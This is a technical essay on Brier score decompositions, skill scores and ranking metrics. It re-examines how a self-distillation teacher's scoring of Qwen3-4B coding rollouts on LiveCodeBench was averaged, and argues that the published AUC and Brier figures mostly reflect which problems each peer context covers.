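$$B = (\sigma_p - \sigma_y)^2 + 2(\sigma_p\sigma_y - \operatorname{Cov}(p,y)) + (\bar p - \pi)^2.$$

A perfect score therefore requires predictions that are as spread out as the outcomes, perfectly correlated with them and right on average. For Scorer A, the three parts are 0.101, 0.024 and 0.276. The second part, which Hebling Vieira calls the covariance deficit, is easy to misread because it is zero for a constant prediction. All of the constant prediction's 0.1875 comes from the mismatch in spread. A low covariance deficit can mean either that a scorer correlates well with success or that its scores barely vary.

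### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Meteorologists more often use a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It groups rollouts with the same prediction. If $n_k$ rollouts have the prediction $P_k$ and a share $o_k$ of them succeed, then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(P_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

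Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between groups, and higher is better. For the constant prediction of 0.25, both terms are 0.

The near-uniform scorer with the right order has the highest possible resolution, 0.1875, because every rollout at 0.26 succeeds and every rollout at 0.24 fails. Its reliability term is 0.1801, since 0.26 and 0.24 are far from the actual success rates of 1 and 0. The reversed scorer has the same resolution, because resolution measures whether different predictions have different success rates and ignores whether the higher prediction has the higher rate. Yates describes two stock analysts who always forecast either a 20% or a 70% chance that a price will rise. Prices rise 20% of the time when Analyst A predicts 20%, and 70% of the time when A predicts 70%. They always rise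 when Analyst B predicts 20%, and never when B predicts 70%. A smart investor should choose B and reverse the advice. Yet if both analysts use their two forecasts equally often, B's Brier score is 0.565 and A's is 0.185.

A simpler way to calculate the terms comes from Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*. Let $B_{\text{recal}}$ be the Brier score after replacing each prediction with the success rate in its group, and $B_{\text{base}} = \pi(1-\pi)$ the score of the constant base rate. Then

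$$\text{reliability} = B - B_{\text{recal}}, \qquad \text{resolution} = B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{recal}}.$$

Reliability is what recalibration gains, and resolution is how far the recalibrated scorer beats the constant.

This is a problem when every score is different, as average log-probabilities nearly always are. Each group then contains one rollout, so its success rate is 0 or 1 and the resolution reaches its maximum whatever the ranking. Eight random numbers would have the same resolution as Scorer A. Researchers usually sort scores into bins instead, but Siegert notes that the three terms then generally don't add up to the original Brier score, because the calculation replaces each prediction with its bin's average. Taking differences between Brier scores avoids this mismatch but not overfitting, which is the subject of *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts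 through decomposition*. When the same data are used to recalibrate a forecast and to test it, the estimate of how well the recalibrated forecast could do is too optimistic.

### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score compares a scorer with the constant base rate:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{B}{\pi(1-\pi)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, the constant prediction has a score of 0, and any forecast worse than the constant has a negative score. Scorer A gets −1.14, and the near-uniform scorers get +0.04 and −0.04. After the best linear recalibration, the skill score equals $r^2$.

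A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without a constant prediction's score for comparison. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, points out that an assessor that always outputs the success rate $q$ gets $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 when half the answers are correct, 0.09 when 10% are and 0.0099 when 1% are. Yates describes two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The disease was present in 10% of the first diagnostician's patients and 45% of the second's, which makes their skill scores −0.44 and +0.07. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than a constant prediction, despite having the better Brier score.

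Choosing a good constant still requires some knowledge. Predicting a constant $c$ scores $\pi(1-\pi) + (c-\pi)^2$, and Yates remarks that a banker can choose a much better $c$ for loan defaults than a layperson can. A teacher's constant may be right by accident. The sigmoid function turns an average log-probability of −1.10 into 0.25, so a teacher that gave about −1.10 to every rollout would match the base-rate score on our problem. A teacher that gave every rollout −0.34 would predict 0.42 and score 0.215. Neither teacher would distinguish between rollouts, and their scores would differ only because they assigned the text different average log-probabilities.

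Siegert also warns that the average success rate is often too weak a baseline, and recommends using the best forecast available without the scorer. Suppose we pool results from two problems with equally many rollouts, and students solve one 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. Predicting the overall rate of 50% for every rollout gives a Brier score of 0.25, while predicting each problem's own rate gives 0.16. A teacher with a Brier score of 0.20 has a skill score of +0.20 against the first baseline and −0.25 against the second. The positive skill score could come entirely from recognising the easier problem.

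### Why a proper score allows this

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that the true probability has the lowest expected score and every other prediction does worse. If a rollout succeeds with probability $q$ and the prediction is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The left-hand side weights the squared error for each outcome by that outcome's probability. A prediction 0.1 above or below the true probability of success therefore raises the expected Brier score by 0.01.

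This guarantee is about different predictions for the same rollout, so it doesn't ensure that a scorer with more information will beat one with less. A scorer whose only information is that a quarter of rollouts succeed gets its best expected Brier score by predicting 0.25 every time. Scorer A has much more information, but it predicts 0.60 for its least promising rollout, whose chance of success is close to 0.

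Let $q_i$ be the true probability that rollout $i$ succeeds. Over many rollouts, a scorer's expected Brier score is the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$, which no scorer can avoid, plus the mean squared distance between its predictions and the true probabilities. For the constant base rate, that distance is the variance of the $q_i$. A scorer therefore beats the constant, in expectation, only if its predictions are closer to the true probabilities than the base rate is, which is hard when those probabilities hardly vary.

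Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, used simulations to show how demanding it can be. He drew true risks from several distributions, generated outcomes from them and scored predictions that equalled the true risks exactly. Each setting had 5,000 simulated datasets. With 1,000 cases per dataset, the median results were:

| True risks | Brier score of perfect predictions | Improvement on the base rate |
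|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| From a model of smoking | 0.168 | 0.026 |
| From a model of osteoporosis | 0.054 | 0.011 |

A score near $\pi(1-\pi)$ therefore doesn't prove that a model is useless. Even perfect predictions can score worse than the constant by chance. With 300 cases and true risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, this happened in 6% of the simulated datasets. The simulations also show why Brier scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Osteoporosis predictions that were 0.1 too high scored 0.064, which is better than the 0.168 that perfect smoking predictions scored. In the journal version, which has the same title, Hoessly (2026) adds that good predictions score near or above the base-rate score mainly in small samples. He recommends comparing models on the same data, including a constant baseline, and reporting bootstrap confidence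 intervals.

The warning about small samples applies fully to groups of eight rollouts. The warning about true risks applies less to complete rollouts than to patients. Even a perfect forecaster can't be certain whether a patient will develop a disease, but someone who completely understood a finished program could correctly predict 0 or 1 for whether it passes a fixed set of tests. A Brier score near $\pi(1-\pi)$ on a large sample thus means that the teacher either missed information in the rollout or expressed it on the wrong scale.

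### The same ranking with different Brier scores

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated how much a wrong scale worsens the Brier score. They began with a calibrated model of a disease that affects 20% of patients, then shifted all its log-odds up or down by a fixed amount. The shifts don't change the order of the patients, so every version has an AUC of 0.75. The skill scores below use the constant prediction of 20% as the baseline.

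| Version | Shift in log-odds | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.1386 | 0.13 |
| Underestimates risk | −1 | 0.1540 | 0.04 |
| Constant 20% (AUC 0.5) | – | 0.1600 | 0 |
| Overestimates risk | +1 | 0.1708 | −0.07 |
| Severely underestimates risk | −2 | 0.1760 | −0.10 |

Because the disease is uncommon, overestimating risk raises the Brier score more than underestimating it by the same amount in log-odds. For a patient with a risk of 16%, adding 1 to the log-odds raises the prediction to 34%, while subtracting 1 lowers it to 7%. The upward error is about twice as large, so after squaring it adds nearly four times as much to the Brier score on average.

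That preference can be wrong in practice. If missing the disease is much worse than treating a healthy patient, doctors would rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it. Assel and colleagues therefore recommend net benefit, the share of patients who are correctly treated minus a weighted share who are treated unnecessarily. When doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, the overestimating model has a net benefit of 0.158 and the underestimating one 0.148. Assel and colleagues object to the Brier score only as a way to choose a model for clinical use, not as a general measure of predictions. A developer who wants to keep nearly every successful rollout on a hard benchmark has a similar reason to prefer overestimates.

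*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the language model Qwen3-30B predicted which credit card complaints would end in monetary relief for the customer. Of the 10,000 test complaints, 16.9% ended in relief. The model had an AUC of 0.73, but its Brier score was 0.364, worse than the 0.141 from always predicting the previous year's rate.

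The model's average prediction was 0.509, so squared bias explains about 0.116 of the difference. The rest, roughly the same amount, arises because the predictions were also far too extreme. For the 30% of complaints it rated highest, the model gave predictions close to 1, but only about three in ten of those customers received relief. Correcting the average alone, which was enough for Scorer A, would still leave this model with a Brier score of about 0.248. After Sudjianto and Burakov recalibrated it on complaints from the previous year, its Brier score fell to 0.137 and its AUC stayed at 0.73.

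The recalibrated model's Brier score is only 0.004 better than the constant's, but its ranking can still be useful, depending on the decision. Suppose a missed relief case carries a loss of 0.8 and an unnecessary review a loss of 0.2, and the bank reviews every complaint with a predicted probability above 0.2. The total loss per 1,000 complaints is then 135.4 with the constant and 100.7 with the recalibrated model. With losses of 0.7 and 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.3, the totals are much closer, at 118.4 and 116.0.

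### Tests for degenerate output

A low Brier score may come from good discrimination or from predictions close to the base rate. Four checks help to tell these apart. The table shows their results for the eight rollouts, with recalibration fitted and tested on the same data for illustration.

| Scorer | Standard deviation of scores | Skill score | Brier score after best linear recalibration | Average Brier score after shuffling |
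|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.115 | −1.14 | 0.080 | 0.476 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Near-uniform, right order | 0.009 | +0.04 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Near-uniform, reversed order | 0.009 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.188 |

The quickest check is the standard deviation of the outputs, which limits how far a scorer can beat the base rate. Even with a perfect correlation and no bias, the improvement can't exceed $2\sigma_p\sigma_y - \sigma_p^2$. At a base rate of 25%, a standard deviation of 0.01 allows an improvement of at most 0.0086. If a teacher with so little spread has a much better Brier score than another teacher, the other teacher must be worse than predicting the base rate. Low spread doesn't show that the ranking is bad, however, since the near-uniform scorer had the right order.

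The skill score shows whether the teacher beats a constant prediction. A value near zero and a small standard deviation typically indicate degenerate output. A clearly negative value, like Scorer A's, more often indicates a scale problem, and recalibration can show whether the scores contain useful information.

Recalibration should be fitted and tested on different data. A developer can split the problems into two halves, fit a logistic curve from scores to outcomes on one half and calculate the Brier score on the other. Splitting by problem keeps rollouts of the same problem from appearing in both halves. The curve can take average log-probabilities directly, which avoids the arbitrary sigmoid conversion, and with only two parameters it is less prone to overfitting than a large number of bins. If the recalibrated scores can't beat the first half's success rate used as a constant, the test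 gives no evidence that they contain usable information. The sign of the slope shows whether higher scores indicate success or failure. Both near-uniform scorers reach a Brier score of 0 in the table, but the reversed one needs a negative slope because its higher scores indicate failure.

Sudjianto and Burakov show why a calibration check can't replace this test. In their check, attributed to Alan Turing, the average odds against the actual outcome should be 1 for a calibrated forecast. The constant prediction got 0.99 and a small model with an AUC of 0.48 got 0.95, so both passed. Their best model, with an AUC of 0.80 and the lowest Brier score, got 1.70, mainly because of a few confident mistakes.

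Randomly shuffling the scores among the rollouts shows how much the covariance contributes to the Brier score. Shuffling keeps the scores' mean and variance the same but makes the expected covariance zero, so the Brier score rises by $2\operatorname{Cov}(p,y)$ on average. Scorer A's Brier score rises from 0.401 to an average of 0.476, while the constant prediction's stays the same and the reversed scorer's improves. The size of the rise depends on the spread of the scores as well as their ranking, which makes it unsuitable for comparing teachers. Scorer A and the near-uniform scorer with the right order both rank perfectly, but the rise is ten times larger for Scorer A. A better measure is the share of shuffles with a Brier score at least as good as the original, which is 1 in 28 on average for both.

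When the data cover many problems, the scores should be shuffled only among rollouts of the same problem. Each problem then keeps its average score, so the teacher keeps any credit for recognising easy problems. If every problem has the same number of rollouts, the shuffle raises the Brier score on average by twice the mean within-problem covariance between score and outcome. If a teacher's pooled Brier score beats the base rate but doesn't rise under this shuffle, the teacher is predicting which problems are easy, and its scores don't help identify which rollouts of a problem succeeded.

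## Seven teacher contexts compared on coding problems: the ranking metrics

Yu and colleagues studied what a self-distillation teacher should see in its prompt. They used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems released between February and May 2025. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, wrote rollouts for these problems, and a verifier checked them. The same model then scored each rollout by its average log-probability under seven contexts. The contexts differed only in which other rollouts of the same problem, called peers, the prompt contained. All the metrics are within-prompt.

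The prompt templates in the paper's code repository, *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)* by viviable, label a successful peer "Correct solution" and a failed one "A known failed solution (avoid repeating this mistake)". The "second success" context seems to contain only the second successful peer, based on the repository's list of conditions.

| Context | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairwise accuracy | AUC | Point-biserial |
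|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | −0.0024 | −0.0031 | 0.1275 | 0.1283 | −0.0037 |
| One failure | 0.0097 | 0.0095 | 0.1326 | 0.1332 | 0.0052 |
| First success | 0.0988 | 0.1262 | 0.3211 | 0.3217 | 0.0859 |
| Second success | 0.1190 | 0.1632 | 0.3528 | 0.3547 | 0.1065 |
| All solutions | 0.1260 | 0.1623 | 0.3550 | 0.3556 | 0.1107 |
| One success, one failure | 0.1122 | 0.1326 | 0.4045 | 0.4045 | 0.1038 |
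| Two successes, one failure | 0.1595 | 0.1879 | 0.4733 | 0.4733 | 0.1520 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that successful peers matter most, because every context with at least one has a pairwise accuracy above 0.32, compared with 0.13 without peers. A failed peer does almost nothing alone, but adding one to a successful peer raises pairwise accuracy from 0.32 to 0.40. They take this as a sign that failures sharpen a boundary that successes alone leave blurred. Two successes and one failure give the highest value in all five columns, and showing every available solution brings no further gain. (They also write that the second-success context slightly outperforms the all-solutions context on most metrics, but of these five it is ahead only on τ.)

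### An AUC of 0.13 with a τ of zero

The AUC of 0.1283 without peers does not fit the published τ of −0.0031. When no scores tie, τ equals 2·AUC − 1, so it should be about −0.74. Taken literally, the AUC means that failures outscore successes in 87% of pairs. Reversing the teacher's scores would then give an AUC of 0.87, which would make the teacher very useful.

The gap must arise because the two averages treat some problems differently, or include problems for which the metrics have no value. Averaging over problems can't explain it, because the average of 2·AUC − 1 is twice the average AUC, minus 1. Ties can't explain it either, because they would pull pairwise accuracy below AUC, and those two columns never differ by more than 0.002.

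Yu and colleagues attribute the low values to the 57% of problems on which no rollout succeeded. They add that correct solutions are so improbable under the model that the teacher finds them "genuinely surprising". Only the first explanation is good, because a problem without successes has no correct rollout for the teacher to score. Its AUC is therefore undefined, and it lowers the average only if the calculation counts an undefined AUC as zero.

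Entering a zero affects the metrics very differently. A random scorer gets zero on average for τ, ρ and the point-biserial correlation, and also for 2·AUC − 1, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score*. For AUC and pairwise accuracy, however, zero means that every pair is in the wrong order.

Suppose the averages count every undefined value as zero. Let $m$ be the share of mixed groups among the problems in an average, and $A$ the mean AUC on those groups. With almost no ties,

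$$\text{AUC}_{\text{reported}} = mA, \qquad \tau_{\text{reported}} = m(2A - 1),$$

and therefore

$$m = 2\,\text{AUC}_{\text{reported}} - \tau_{\text{reported}}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{reported}}}{m}.$$

Without peers, the share of mixed groups $m$ is 0.26 and the AUC on those groups $A$ is 0.49, so the teacher ranks at chance. With two successes and one failure, $m$ is 0.76 and $A$ is 0.62. The reported AUC is 3.7 times as high in the second case. Most of the increase comes from $m$, which is 2.9 times as high, while $A$ is only 1.26 times as high.

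### Which problems each average includes

The rollouts and their outcomes are the same under every context, so the share of mixed groups should be the same too. That share also can't exceed 43% if 57% of problems have no success. But the formula gives between 52% and 76% for every context with a successful peer, so the averages for different contexts must cover different problems.

The likely reason is that a rollout can't be its own peer. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026), which also builds teacher prompts from a student's correct rollouts, excludes the rollout being scored because the teacher would otherwise see a complete copy of it and reward copying. Hübotter and colleagues used a successful attempt as its own sample solution, but the viviable repository doesn't do this by default.

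One of the paper's examples shows the effect of this rule. In this problem, each person wears a numbered bib and looks at someone else, and the program must find the bib number that the wearer of each bib is looking at. At the first training step, one rollout solved the problem and seven failed, mostly by confusing people's own numbers with their bib numbers. A teacher that needs a successful peer can score only the seven failures, because the one success has no other success to be paired with. The AUC is therefore undefined even though the group was mixed, since all the scored rollouts are failures.

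Yu and colleagues don't publish the number of problems behind each average, but the rule is strict enough for a reader to work it out. Of the 131 problems, 57% had no success. Only a count of 75 rounds to that percentage, so the other 56 had at least one success. The no-peer average implies that 26% of the 131 groups, or 34, are mixed. If each problem has eight rollouts, the remaining 22 of the 56 must have eight successes.

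A failed peer is available on the 109 problems with at least one failure. The formula gives a mixed share of 0.257, or 28 of the 109, so six of the 34 mixed groups have dropped out. These are presumably the groups with exactly one failure, where the failed rollout has no failed peer. A successful peer is available on 56 problems, and the formula gives 29 mixed groups among them. The five that dropped out are presumably problems with exactly one success, like the bib problem.

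These numbers predict the result for one success and one failure without further adjustment. On each of the 34 mixed problems, at least one rollout can have both a successful and a failed peer. The scored rollouts still include both outcomes on 34 − 6 − 5 = 23 of these problems, a share of 0.676. The published averages also give 0.676, whereas 22 problems would have given 0.647 and 24 would have given 0.706.

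For the second-success context, the same reasoning gives 51 problems, and the formula gives about 28 mixed ones. That is one fewer than 29, which is consistent with one problem having exactly two successes. The context with two successes and one failure should then cover 34 − 5 = 29 problems, of which 29 − 6 − 1 = 22 are mixed. That share, 0.759, matches the one calculated from the published averages.

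| Context | Problems in average | Still mixed | Share from counts | Share from published averages | AUC on mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 131 | 34 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.49 |
| One failure | 109 | 28 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.52 |
| First success | 56 | 29 | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.62 |
| Second success | 51 | 28 | 0.549 | 0.546 | 0.65 |
| All solutions | 51 | 28 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.65 |
| One success, one failure | 34 | 23 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.60 |
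| Two successes, one failure | 29 | 22 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.62 |

The small mismatch for the second success is about what a few tied scores would produce, and that context has the largest gap between pairwise accuracy and AUC. The all-solutions result fits if that context also requires two successful peers. The paper's main text describes the all-solutions context as containing all the rollouts, but its appendix groups it with the success-only contexts, which fits the counts better.

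An AUC of 0.13 next to a τ of zero could also arise if undefined groups were counted as zero for AUC and pairwise accuracy but left out of τ. The AUC on mixed groups would then be (1 + τ)/2, and the context with two successes and one failure would rank first at 0.59, just ahead of the second-success and all-solutions contexts at 0.58. But this would require 33.7 mixed groups among the 131 problems without peers, and rounding in the published figures is too small to explain the fraction. It is therefore much more likely that undefined groups were counted as zero in every column.

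This is still a reconstruction from averages. Either the repository's script for these metrics, compute_teacher_signal_metrics.py, or a list of the problems behind each average would be enough to check it. A further hint is that the repository's instructions for plotting the results use a setting called "effective_only", a natural name for leaving out problems where the requested peers are missing.

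### Coverage and discrimination

The published AUC and pairwise accuracy reflect both a context's discrimination and its coverage, which is the number of problems on which successes can be compared with failures. A context that requires more peers has lower coverage, because fewer problems have enough of them. Here, lower coverage raised the context's reported score, since most of the excluded problems would have counted as zero.

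The effect is large enough to reverse the result. If every context had been averaged over all 131 problems, with a zero wherever no comparison was possible, the AUC for two successes and one failure would be 0.105, lower than the 0.128 without peers, even though the teacher ranks better with them. Neither average is a sensible measure of discrimination, but the second at least uses the same problems throughout.

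On the mixed groups alone, the second-success and all-solutions contexts have the highest AUC, at 0.65. The context with two successes and one failure ties with the first-success context for the next highest, at 0.62. Adding a failed peer to one successful peer raised the reported pairwise accuracy from 0.32 to 0.40 but lowers the AUC on mixed groups from 0.62 to 0.60, so the claim that failures improve the teacher's judgement is also no longer supported.

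These averages don't show that adding a failure to the context makes the teacher worse. The average for one success includes six problems with exactly one failure, which the average for one success plus one failure leaves out. If the two contexts ranked equally well on their 23 shared problems, an average AUC of 0.71 on those six would account for the whole difference. The six problems could likewise explain the second-success context's lead over two successes and one failure, if their average AUC were 0.73. Each of the six has only seven success–failure pairs, all involving the same failed rollout, so averages that high could easily arise by chance.

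The results would be noisy even without this problem. If the scores were random, the mean AUC over 22 groups of eight rollouts, with three to six successes each, would have a standard error of about 0.05. The mean AUC of 0.62 for the context with two successes and one failure is about two and a half standard errors above chance, so some improvement in ranking is likely. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two contexts is much harder to interpret. The teacher scores the same rollouts in each context, so some of the noise cancels in a direct comparison, but the published averages don't show how much.

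A fairer comparison would report AUC on only the 22 problems that remain mixed under every context, and report coverage separately. It wouldn't need any new rollouts. Without it, the results support the claim that seeing a successful peer helps Qwen3-4B rank its own programs, raising AUC from no better than chance to about 0.6 to 0.65, but they don't establish which mixture of peers is best.

Coverage also matters, because a context is only useful in training on problems where it exists. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) also gives the teacher a successful rollout from the student's own group, and notes that the method breaks down when a group has no successes or no failures. Here 75 of the 131 problems are unsolved, so a teacher that depends on successful peers has none to use on them. A failed peer is available on all 75, but AUC can't show whether it improves the teacher's scores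 there, because there are no successes to rank.

### Comparison with the training results

Yu and colleagues also trained students on LiveCodeBench and multiple-choice chemistry questions, using different peer contexts. They report mean@8, the average success rate over eight attempts at each problem, and pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The AUC columns below come from the most similar context in the scoring test, which covered only LiveCodeBench.

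| Context in training | LiveCodeBench mean@8 | LiveCodeBench pass@8 | Chemistry mean@8 | Reported AUC | AUC on mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 46.72 | 54.86 | 35.67 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| One success | 49.49 | 64.34 | 51.90 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Two successes | 55.62 | 64.02 | 52.62 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Eight solutions, 2 hours | 58.43 | 63.68 | 73.57 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One success, one failure | 58.90 | 62.01 | 60.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
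| Two successes, one failure | 61.82 | 67.23 | 74.29 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The reported AUC ranks the six contexts in the same order as the LiveCodeBench mean@8. The AUC on mixed groups has a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the training results. This might suggest that the reported AUC was the better measure after all.

But the share of mixed groups puts the contexts in the same order, apart from a tie, and that share depends on the number and kind of peers a context requires, not on how the teacher scores anything. Contexts with more varied peers may well train better students, because they contain more information or because they give the teacher useful material on more problems. In that case, the reported AUC would follow the training results even if the teacher's ranking never changed.

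The two experiments also used different models. Qwen3-4B did the scoring, but the training results for one success and for two successes plus one failure are identical to those for Qwen3-8B elsewhere in the paper. The larger model may make better use of its peers. Hübotter and colleagues found that the advantage of their self-distillation method, SDPO, over GRPO grew with model size, which they attribute to better learning from the prompt.

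The contexts in training and in the scoring test also do not match exactly. "Two successes" in training means two peers in one prompt, and no context in the scoring test contains that. The one-success result on LiveCodeBench is identical to the paper's result for SDPO, whose teacher context can also include error messages from failed programs. In training, a context uses whatever peers exist, so if a problem has only one successful peer, the context includes just that one. The scoring test seems to leave out rollouts whose context is incomplete. A teacher trained under the label "two successes, one failure" is therefore also used on many problems that its reported AUC does not cover.

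Some of the training differences are clearly larger than noise. On LiveCodeBench, the context with one success and the context with two successes and one failure differ by more than 12 points, while Hübotter and colleagues' runs with the same model and benchmark had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points over three seeds. By that standard, the eight-solution context and the context with one success and one failure are too close to rank. Their order reverses if the eight-solution run continues for four hours, which brings it to 58.95. On chemistry, the longer run reaches 81.25 and overtakes every other context, so the evidence there for using a small set of peers depends partly on training time.

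The effect of a failed peer also depends on the measure. Adding a failed peer to a context with a single success raised LiveCodeBench mean@8 by 9.4 points but lowered pass@8 by 2.3 points. The student solved slightly fewer problems at least once in eight attempts, but a much larger share of its attempts succeeded.

The failure-only teacher is the hardest to reconcile with a simple link between ranking quality and training gains. Its AUC on mixed groups is 0.52, close to chance, yet the student's LiveCodeBench mean@8 rose from 30.97 before training to 46.72, above GRPO's 43.65. On chemistry, the same kind of context left the student at 35.67, below the untrained model's 42.98. The scoring test did not include chemistry, so it can't show whether the teacher ranked chemistry answers worse than coding answers.

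The chemistry results also need some caution because the paper reports two different scores for SDPO. The main results give it 62.91, well below the 74.29 for two successes and one failure. A later table, with standard deviations over three runs, gives SDPO 73.22 ± 2.5 and the peer method 74.29 ± 2.0, which makes them practically tied. Hübotter and colleagues report 73.2 for SDPO after one hour with the same model, which agrees with the higher figure. Yu and colleagues also weaken their claim in the ICML 2026 abstract, from improving on the baselines "consistently" to improving on them "on most of the benchmarks". On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, for example, GRPO scores slightly higher than their method, 25.80 to 25.41.

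A related comparison by Hübotter and colleagues supports testing a teacher's scores instead of its answers. Before training, the teacher itself succeeded on LiveCodeBench problems 42.4% of the time with a sample solution from the student's own rollouts, and 42.5% when it also saw the output of the failed program. The students trained with these two contexts reached 42.6% and 48.3%. Adding the program output barely changed the teacher's own success rate but made the teacher considerably more useful for training. Scoring the student's actual rollouts is at least closer to what the teacher does in training. However, Yu and colleagues would need to test the same model, contexts and problems in both experiments to show that a higher AUC predicts a better student.

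## The failure-only teacher with the lowest Brier score

The teacher that saw only a failed rollout ranked attempts about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.52 on mixed groups. It also had the lowest Brier score of the seven contexts that Yu and colleagues compared.

| Context | Brier score | AUC on mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.1728 | 0.52 |
| No peers | 0.2071 | 0.49 |
| One success, one failure | 0.2701 | 0.60 |
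| Two successes, one failure | 0.2908 | 0.62 |
| First success | 0.2986 | 0.62 |
| All solutions | 0.3124 | 0.65 |
| Second success | 0.3139 | 0.65 |

The two teachers that rank rollouts at chance level have the best Brier scores, and the two with the highest AUC have the worst. All five contexts with a successful peer have Brier scores above 0.25, which is what a teacher would get by answering 0.5 for every rollout. Yu and colleagues call the Brier score of their preferred context, two successes and one failure, "competitive", but it is the fourth best of seven.

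They attribute the 0.1728 to "a degenerate near-uniform output" because the same teacher's ranking metrics are close to zero. They are right that the low score isn't evidence that the teacher is useful, but near-uniform output does not by itself produce a low Brier score. Judging by the published numbers, a simpler cause is probably that the failure-only average leaves out every problem the student always solved.

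### The sigmoid of a log-probability

The sigmoid function converts log-odds into a probability. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, so the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. But an average log-probability of 0 means that the teacher gave every token a probability of 1. Applying the sigmoid to this average therefore turns complete certainty about the text into a 50% chance of success, and anything less certain into a lower chance.

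| Average log-probability | Sigmoid | Squared error if the rollout succeeded | Squared error if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.276 | 0.226 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.387 | 0.143 |
| −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.534 | 0.072 |

However well the teacher ranks rollouts, each success adds a squared error of at least 0.25 and each failure adds at most 0.25. Suppose one teacher gives every success −0.1 and every failure −0.5, on problems where 80% of rollouts succeed. Its ranking is perfect and its Brier score is 0.249. Another teacher gives every rollout −0.5, on problems where 15% of rollouts succeed. Its scores don't rank the rollouts at all, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.179.

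The Brier score of a constant output $p$, which is $\pi(1-\pi) + (p-\pi)^2$ at a success rate of π, simplifies to

$$B = p^2 + \pi(1-2p).$$

Many combinations of $p$ and π give 0.1728:

| Average log-probability | Constant output $p$ | Success rate π |
|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.10 | 20.4% |
| −1.39 | 0.20 | 22.1% |
| −0.85 | 0.30 | 20.7% |
| −0.62 | 0.35 | 16.8% |
| −0.41 | 0.40 | 6.4% |

No combination works if the average log-probability is above −0.34, because even failures then have a squared error above 0.1728. A constant log-probability of −0.1, for example, gives a Brier score between 0.226 and 0.276, whatever the success rate. So a near-uniform teacher also needs fairly low log-probabilities to get a score like this one.

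A constant output can reach a Brier score of 0.1728 only if no more than 22% of the rollouts succeed. Yu and colleagues report a success rate of 28.8% for the untrained Qwen3-4B on this benchmark, and at that rate the best possible constant scores 0.205. If the failure-only teacher's output really was near-uniform, its average Brier score must cover a harder set of rollouts than the whole benchmark.

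### Success rates in the seven averages

The mix of problems probably differs between contexts, because each context covers only the problems where the required peers exist. The counts reconstructed from the ranking metrics were 75 problems with no successes, 34 with mixed results and 22 on which all eight rollouts succeeded. The failure-only context drops those 22, which have no failed rollout to show the teacher, and keeps all 75 unsolved problems. A context that needs a successful peer drops the 75. Groups that are all successes or all failures count in full in the Brier average.

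The same counts narrow down the success rates. Among the mixed problems, five have one success, one has two, six have seven successes, and the other 22 have between three and six. The overall success rate is therefore between 28% and 34%, which agrees with the reported 28.8%. The estimates below assume that 28.8% is correct and weight every problem equally. The skill score compares each teacher with a constant prediction of the success rate in that teacher's own context.

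| Context | Estimated success rate | Published Brier score | Brier score of a constant −0.53 | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 15% | 0.173 | 0.176 | −0.35 |
| No peers | 29% | 0.207 | 0.212 | −0.01 |
| One success, one failure | 47% | 0.270 | 0.258 | −0.09 |
| Two successes, one failure | 54% | 0.291 | 0.277 | −0.17 |
| First success | 66% | 0.299 | 0.309 | −0.34 |
| All solutions | 72% | 0.312 | 0.324 | −0.56 |
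| Second success | 72% | 0.314 | 0.324 | −0.57 |

The Brier scores rise with the success rates, and this order holds for any overall rate between 28% and 34%. A hypothetical teacher that gave every rollout in every context an average log-probability of −0.53 would reproduce all seven published scores to within 0.015. The value was chosen to fit the scores, but it is only one number for seven results. The Brier scores could therefore depend almost entirely on which rollouts each context includes.

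The failure-only teacher also looks worse when judged by its skill score. Predicting 15% for every rollout would have given a Brier score of 0.128, much better than the teacher's 0.173. Its skill score is negative across the range of possible success rates, although it could be as high as −0.03 if the overall rate were 34%. The teacher without peers comes much closer to its own baseline.

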